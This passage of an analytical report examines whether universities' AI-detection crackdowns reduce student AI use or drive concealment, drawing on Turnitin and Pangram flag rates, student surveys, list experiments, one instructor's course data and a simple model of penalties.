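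A university that judged its policy by the number of flags would see the same fall of more than 40% whether students were using AI less or rewriting its output. If they were rewriting, they would be using AI as much as before, and an estimate of AI use based on the detector would be about half the true level.

Rewriting also changes who gets caught. The 90 students who rewrote are 60% of the AI users but only a quarter of those caught. The other 54 of the 72 students caught did nothing to hide their AI use. Some of them may have misunderstood the rule or run out of time, and others may not have been able to afford a humanizer. Rewriting also raises honest students' share of all flags from 6% to about 11%.

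### What students admit

Surveys measure AI use without a detector, but they depend on honest answers. YouGov questioned 1,027 domestic undergraduates at British universities between 13 June and 13 July 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Quarter of students ‘believe AI-assisted work will go undetected’* (2025). In YouGov's *How are UK students really using AI*, 3% of students admitted submitting unedited graded work that AI had created entirely, and 8% admitted editing such work first. In total, 9% admitted doing at least one of these, and the share rises to 15% when including students who used AI to write sections of graded work.

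Nearly nine in ten of the students who admitted handing in an entire AI-written piece had edited one at least once. Some may have done so to avoid detection, and others to correct mistakes or add their own ideas. Depending on the practice, between 41% and 58% of the students who had done it called it unacceptable. Among all students, 66% thought a university would probably detect work created entirely by AI, but only 24% thought this very likely.

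Researchers at Edinburgh Napier University ran a larger survey of more than 6,000 students at seven universities. Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026) reports that 67% of those who used AI in their studies said they would not use it in an assessment if told not to. Another 5.2% admitted using it "most of the time" or "always" even when they knew it was forbidden. More than a quarter neither said they would comply nor admitted to routinely breaking the rule.

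An earlier account of the same project, Gow and Illingworth's *It is a temptation to get it to do the work…* (2026), gives a higher figure. Based on about 7,000 responses, it reports that more than 10% of students admitted using AI for all or most assessments even when told not to, and that a further 20% sometimes did. The later figure covers only habitual AI users, so the two may not count the same people. Both accounts conclude that most students are honest most of the time.

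Turnitin (2024) reports that 75% of regular AI users in a 2023 American survey, which it helped to fund, said they would keep using AI even if their institution banned it. The question's wording also matters, because a student could give that answer and still leave AI out of a graded essay.

### How far to trust the answers

Surveys disagree even on how many students use AI, which should not be embarrassing to admit. YouGov found that 66% of students used AI for their degree, and the Edinburgh Napier survey found 68%. The Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI) found 95% among 1,054 undergraduates in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *95% of UK students now use AI*. Some of that gap must come from differences in the questions, since HEPI's *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (2026) counts any form of AI use. The rest may come from which students chose to answer.

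Anonymity affects who will admit to cheating. In *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses*, Delphino (2025) studied a class of 120. More than a quarter of the students who answered an anonymous survey admitted using AI to plagiarise, but only one student agreed to an interview.

A list experiment protects students better than a promise of confidentiality. One group of students receives a list of harmless statements, for example about wearing reading glasses. A second group receives the same list plus a statement that they have used AI to cheat. Everyone reports only how many statements are true for them, so the researcher never learns which ones. If the first group averages 2.50 true statements and the second 2.72, the difference suggests that about 22% of the second group have used AI to cheat.

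*Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* (Nguyen and Goto, 2024) surveyed 1,386 students at a Vietnamese university in May 2023. When asked directly, 9.6% admitted cheating with ChatGPT, but a list experiment produced an estimate of 23.7%. *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools* (Newton, 2025) used a similar experiment with British undergraduates from an anonymous paid panel and estimated that 22% had cheated with AI in the 2023–24 academic year. YouGov's survey a year later found a lower figure, 15%, but it asked about particular practices and didn't use the word "cheat".

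List experiments are imprecise because they rely on a small difference between two averages. With about 460 students in each of the three groups in Vietnam, the margin of error is probably more than ten percentage points either way. Both experiments also let students decide what counted as cheating, so the estimates would miss anyone who thought AI help was acceptable.

Igor Chirikov of the University of California, Berkeley, and colleagues used an indirect method in a much larger survey. According to Kapoor, who interviewed Chirikov for the university, it covered more than 95,000 students at 20 American public universities in spring 2024, and at least 9% of those who used AI had cheated with it. The share was 26% among daily users and 7% among monthly users. Chirikov calls the estimates conservative because students had to recognise that they had broken the rules. He also says the survey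 feels like it is from "a past life" because AI use has grown so much since then.

Direct questions therefore probably understate cheating, but nobody knows by how much. Students' answers are also a poor measure of whether enforcement works, because a crackdown that makes students hide AI use from teachers could make them hide it from researchers too.

### Turnitin's rising share of AI-written essays

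Turnitin's figures depend on its detector rather than on students' honesty. Turnitin reported that the share of submissions scoring 80% or more rose from 3.3% in 2023 to 14.8% since October 2025, but the first figure comes from its original detector and the second from the latest version.

Besides the updates for spun and humanized text, Turnitin's release log, *AI writing detection model*, lists two that raised the detector's recall, or true positive rate. The first came on 14 October 2025, the month the newer figures begin, and the second in February 2026. Old reports keep their old scores, so the University of Bristol warned in *Turnitin AI writing reports update* (2025) that a draft submitted before the October update and the final version submitted after it might receive different scores.

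The rise is much more likely to reflect both an increase in AI writing and better detection than better detection alone. Better detection could in principle produce the whole rise if, for example, AI wrote 16% of essays in both periods and the new version caught 90% of them, which gives 14.4%, close to the reported figure. But the original detector would then have caught only about one AI essay in five, whereas in Weber-Wulff and colleagues' tests it flagged nearly half of even the edited and paraphrased texts. For its detection rate to fall to one in five, nearly all students who used AI in 2023 would have had to disguise it well.

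Turnitin could find out how much each contributed by running its current detector on a sample of essays from 2023. If about 3% of them still scored above 80%, nearly all of the rise would be real. A much higher share would mean that many early users had escaped the original detector.

The figures are better evidence about students who don't hide AI use than about those who do. Since October 2025, Turnitin has recognised most of the text as AI-written in about 15% of essays, long after humanizers went on sale. The students who submitted these essays either didn't try to disguise the AI text or disguised it poorly, and some had nothing to hide because their courses allow AI. The number who disguised it successfully is unknown. If the visible 15% were three-quarters of all AI-written essays, the true share would be 20%, and if they were half, it would be 30%.

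Turnitin has also published figures by country. According to Turnitin's *US Higher Education Students Outsourcing Writing to AI at Twice the Rate* (2026), the share of submissions above 80% between October 2025 and April 2026 was:

| Higher education in | Submissions | Share above 80% AI |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 33 million | 19.4% |
| Australia | 3.1 million | 10.2% |
| United Kingdom | 2.1 million | 9.8% |

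In schools, the share was between 5% and 6% in all three countries. These comparisons use the same detector over the same months. American students may use AI more, but their courses may also allow it more often or set more take-home writing, and British students may be better at hiding it. The figures cover only institutions that have switched the detector on. Times Higher Education's *AI usage higher among American students, finds Turnitin* (2026) reports that about half of the work from American higher education showed "at least some" AI writing, which suggests that the 80% threshold leaves out a lot of lighter use.

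The British figure is hard to reconcile with what British students say. In YouGov's survey, 9% admitted ever having AI create an entire graded piece. If each of them had done so for a third of their essays, only 3% of submissions would be entirely AI-generated, far below Turnitin's 9.8%. Students may have under-reported their AI use, or it may have grown after the summer of 2025. Turnitin also counts international students and postgraduates, whom YouGov left out, and may give a high score to an essay that a student wrote in another language and had AI translate.

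### A course where flags fell from 42% to 6%

The clearest case of flags falling after a crackdown comes from an American course, Communication in the Digital Age. In *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It*, Joseph Reagle (2026) describes running Pangram on about 50 old reading responses per term, short pieces that students had posted on their own web pages. Pangram classified all 278 sampled responses from before ChatGPT's release as human, so false positives are unlikely to explain many of the later flags.

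| Term | Responses sampled | Flagged as AI or mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | 50 | 3 (6%) |
| Autumn 2023 | 50 | 3 (6%) |
| Spring 2024 | 50 | 13 (26%) |
| Spring 2025 | 50 | 9 (18%) |
| Autumn 2025 | 50 | 21 (42%) |
| Spring 2026 | 50 | 3 (6%) |

In spring 2026, Reagle ran every response through Pangram and told students so. AI-written responses received a zero, and students who lied about them faced referral to the university's conduct office. Students also had to link to the version history of their writing, which Reagle checked with Process Feedback's tool.

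Chance can't plausibly explain the change. With samples this small, the true share could have been between about 29% and 56% in the autumn and between 2% and 16% in the spring, and those ranges don't overlap. The uncertainty is somewhat larger than these ranges suggest, because each student wrote several responses and a few heavy users could account for many of the 21. The share had also varied considerably from term to term before.

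Over the 2025–26 academic year, Reagle's courses lost an unprecedented number of students in the first week, after the AI policy was explained. But these departures probably explain only a small part of the drop in AI use. If 42 in every 100 students used AI every time, about 38 of them would have had to leave to bring the share down to 6%, yet the number of surviving responses rose from 114 in the autumn to 157 in the spring. The year in which so many students left also includes the autumn term, when the share was 42%.

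Concealment could explain more of the fall, since Karr and colleagues found that a humanizer can get nearly everything past Pangram. But for concealment to explain the whole fall, about six in seven AI users would have had to disguise their text successfully and produce a matching version history. For a short reading response, that could take as long as writing it. Deterrence is therefore the most likely main cause, alongside some concealment. Reagle is less sure, and writes that some students "might be getting more sneaky". In an earlier post, *Reviewing students' version histories for AI*, Reagle believed that requiring version histories had reduced misconduct but suspected that a few students were typing in AI-generated prose.

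Even if AI use really fell, it would be unclear which measure caused the drop, because Reagle changed several things in the same term and taught a different group of students. Studies of supervised exams have the same weakness. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) discusses a comparison in which students supervised by camera during exams scored 18.6 percentage points lower in economics and 13.5 points lower in geography. The researchers thought the camera had deterred cheating, but nervousness about being watched and other differences between terms could also have lowered the scores.

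In the spring term, Reagle also received the lowest teaching evaluations of any term since 2019, which Reagle attributes partly to students' resentment of the checks. Reagle calls the situation untenable and plans to rely more on in-class quizzes.

### Experiments with announced checks

A controlled experiment would avoid the problem of comparing different classes, but there seems to be only one on announced AI detection. In Tabach's experiment, 21 writers copied from a chatbot about equally whether or not they expected a detector to analyse their text. However, the 12 warned writers exchanged more messages with the chatbot (3.0 per task, against 2.4 for the unwarned writers) and spent about two minutes longer on each task. Tabach also reports that several warned writers gave up the chatbot entirely, while no unwarned writer did.

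This suggests that a warning can lead some people to put more work into AI text and others to abandon it. But the numbers are tiny. The two texts that readers most often took for human came from one warned writer who never used the chatbot. Excluding that writer, readers picked a warned writer's text 52% of the time instead of 54%.

Tabach also cites two older studies of software that finds copied text. Plagiarism among medical students fell from 21% to 2% over successive classes after their university introduced software and penalties together. At the University of Botswana, a warning about Turnitin reduced plagiarism from 20.5% to 16.2%. The drop was larger where there were penalties, but the two universities differ in too many ways for a fair comparison. These figures may also miss students who paraphrase a source instead of copying it, so a drop doesn't necessarily mean that students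 became more honest.

Long-term evidence is also missing. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), which covers academic publishing, concludes that researchers increasingly understand how people could evade checks but still don't know whether people adapt to the checks over time.

A university that teaches many groups of the same course could randomly choose which groups to warn about the checks, then measure AI use in every group with a detector, a list experiment and a short supervised quiz about the essays. If detector flags fell in the warned groups but the other two measures stayed the same, students would be hiding AI use. If all three improved, the warning would have changed how they worked.

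### Punishment and the cost of hiding

The argument for enforcement is that students will break a rule less often if they expect to be punished. Turnitin's *You've asked and we've listened* claims that the company's software helps deter students from using AI writing tools now that it can identify humanized text.

A simple model shows when punishment deters AI use and when it only encourages disguise. Suppose having AI write an essay saves a student G hours and disguising the text takes H hours. The university punishes undisguised AI text with probability p and disguised text with a lower probability q, and the penalty is as bad as losing F hours. Compared with writing the essay honestly, the student gains on average:

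- by submitting AI text undisguised: G − pF
- by disguising it first: G − H − qF

Suppose using AI saves G = 10 hours, disguising it takes H = 2 hours, and the chance of being caught is p = 30% for plain copying and q = 5% for disguised copying. If F is the penalty measured in hours, disguise is better than plain copying once F is greater than H ÷ (p − q), which is 8 hours. It is worse than honest work only once F is greater than (G − H) ÷ q, which is 160 hours.

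| Penalty (F) | Gain from undisguised AI text | Gain from disguised AI text | Best choice for the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 8.5 | 7.75 | Submit it undisguised |
| 50 hours | −5 | 5.5 | Disguise it |
| 200 hours | −50 | −2 | Write the essay |

In this example, disguising AI use is the best choice at any penalty between 8 and 160 hours. A university that raised its penalty from 5 hours to 50 would see far fewer flags but just as much AI use, which is the main objection to relying on harsher punishment.

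Catching more disguised text works better. If q rose from 5% to 20%, a penalty of 40 hours instead of 160 would be enough to make honest work the best choice. Making disguise take longer also helps. If it took 8 hours instead of 2, with q still at 5%, disguise would be the best choice only for penalties between 32 and 40 hours. Reagle's rules may have worked partly because students had to disguise both the text and its history to save a modest amount of work.

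Students act on their perceived chances of being caught, which may be wrong, and many don't consider those chances at all. Wonkhe's *Trained to stop learning* (2026), based on focus groups and a survey of 1,055 British students, reports that ethics and the value of learning mattered much more to students deciding how to use AI than the risk of detection did. Students would like to believe this about themselves, and the focus groups consisted of student representatives, who may be unusually conscientious. Still, these motives are a plausible reason why most students don't cheat even where they could easily get away with it.

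Penalties can also discourage students from disclosing AI use. One language student told Wonkhe's researchers that they avoided AI partly because declaring it might affect their mark. Another student, who had used AI and was asked to sign a statement denying it, said it seemed that "you guys want us to lie". Students who use AI heavily are presumably the least likely to declare it, so the penalty falls mostly on those who are honest about using it.

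A lighter response may encourage disclosure. *AIDetection* (2025) describes a writing class that allowed AI if students acknowledged it, but most students didn't acknowledge it. The teacher used software to look for unusual characters that AI tools can leave in a text and had students work through examples of when to acknowledge AI. The teacher asked those who had used it without saying so only to email the details. Every student the software flagged turned out to have used AI, and in later assignments students acknowledged it correctly. This was a single class, however, and a student who had removed the characters could have continued to hide their AI use.

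Wonkhe's researchers found that students also used AI differently when they expected to be tested on the material later. A mathematics student said she needed to do her own assignments because she had an exam at the end of term. A computing student at the same university, whose module had only coursework, had AI structure an entire assignment and described working on "autopilot". Exams don't require anyone to prove where an essay came from, and humanizers can't help students pass them without learning the material.

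Reagle's planned quizzes follow the same logic. They will sometimes ask students to reproduce a question or insight they shared before class, which students should be able to do if they did the reading or at least paid attention to a chatbot's account of it. The tradeoff is that reading responses will no longer have to be well written, and good writing was one of the things the old assignment was meant to teach.
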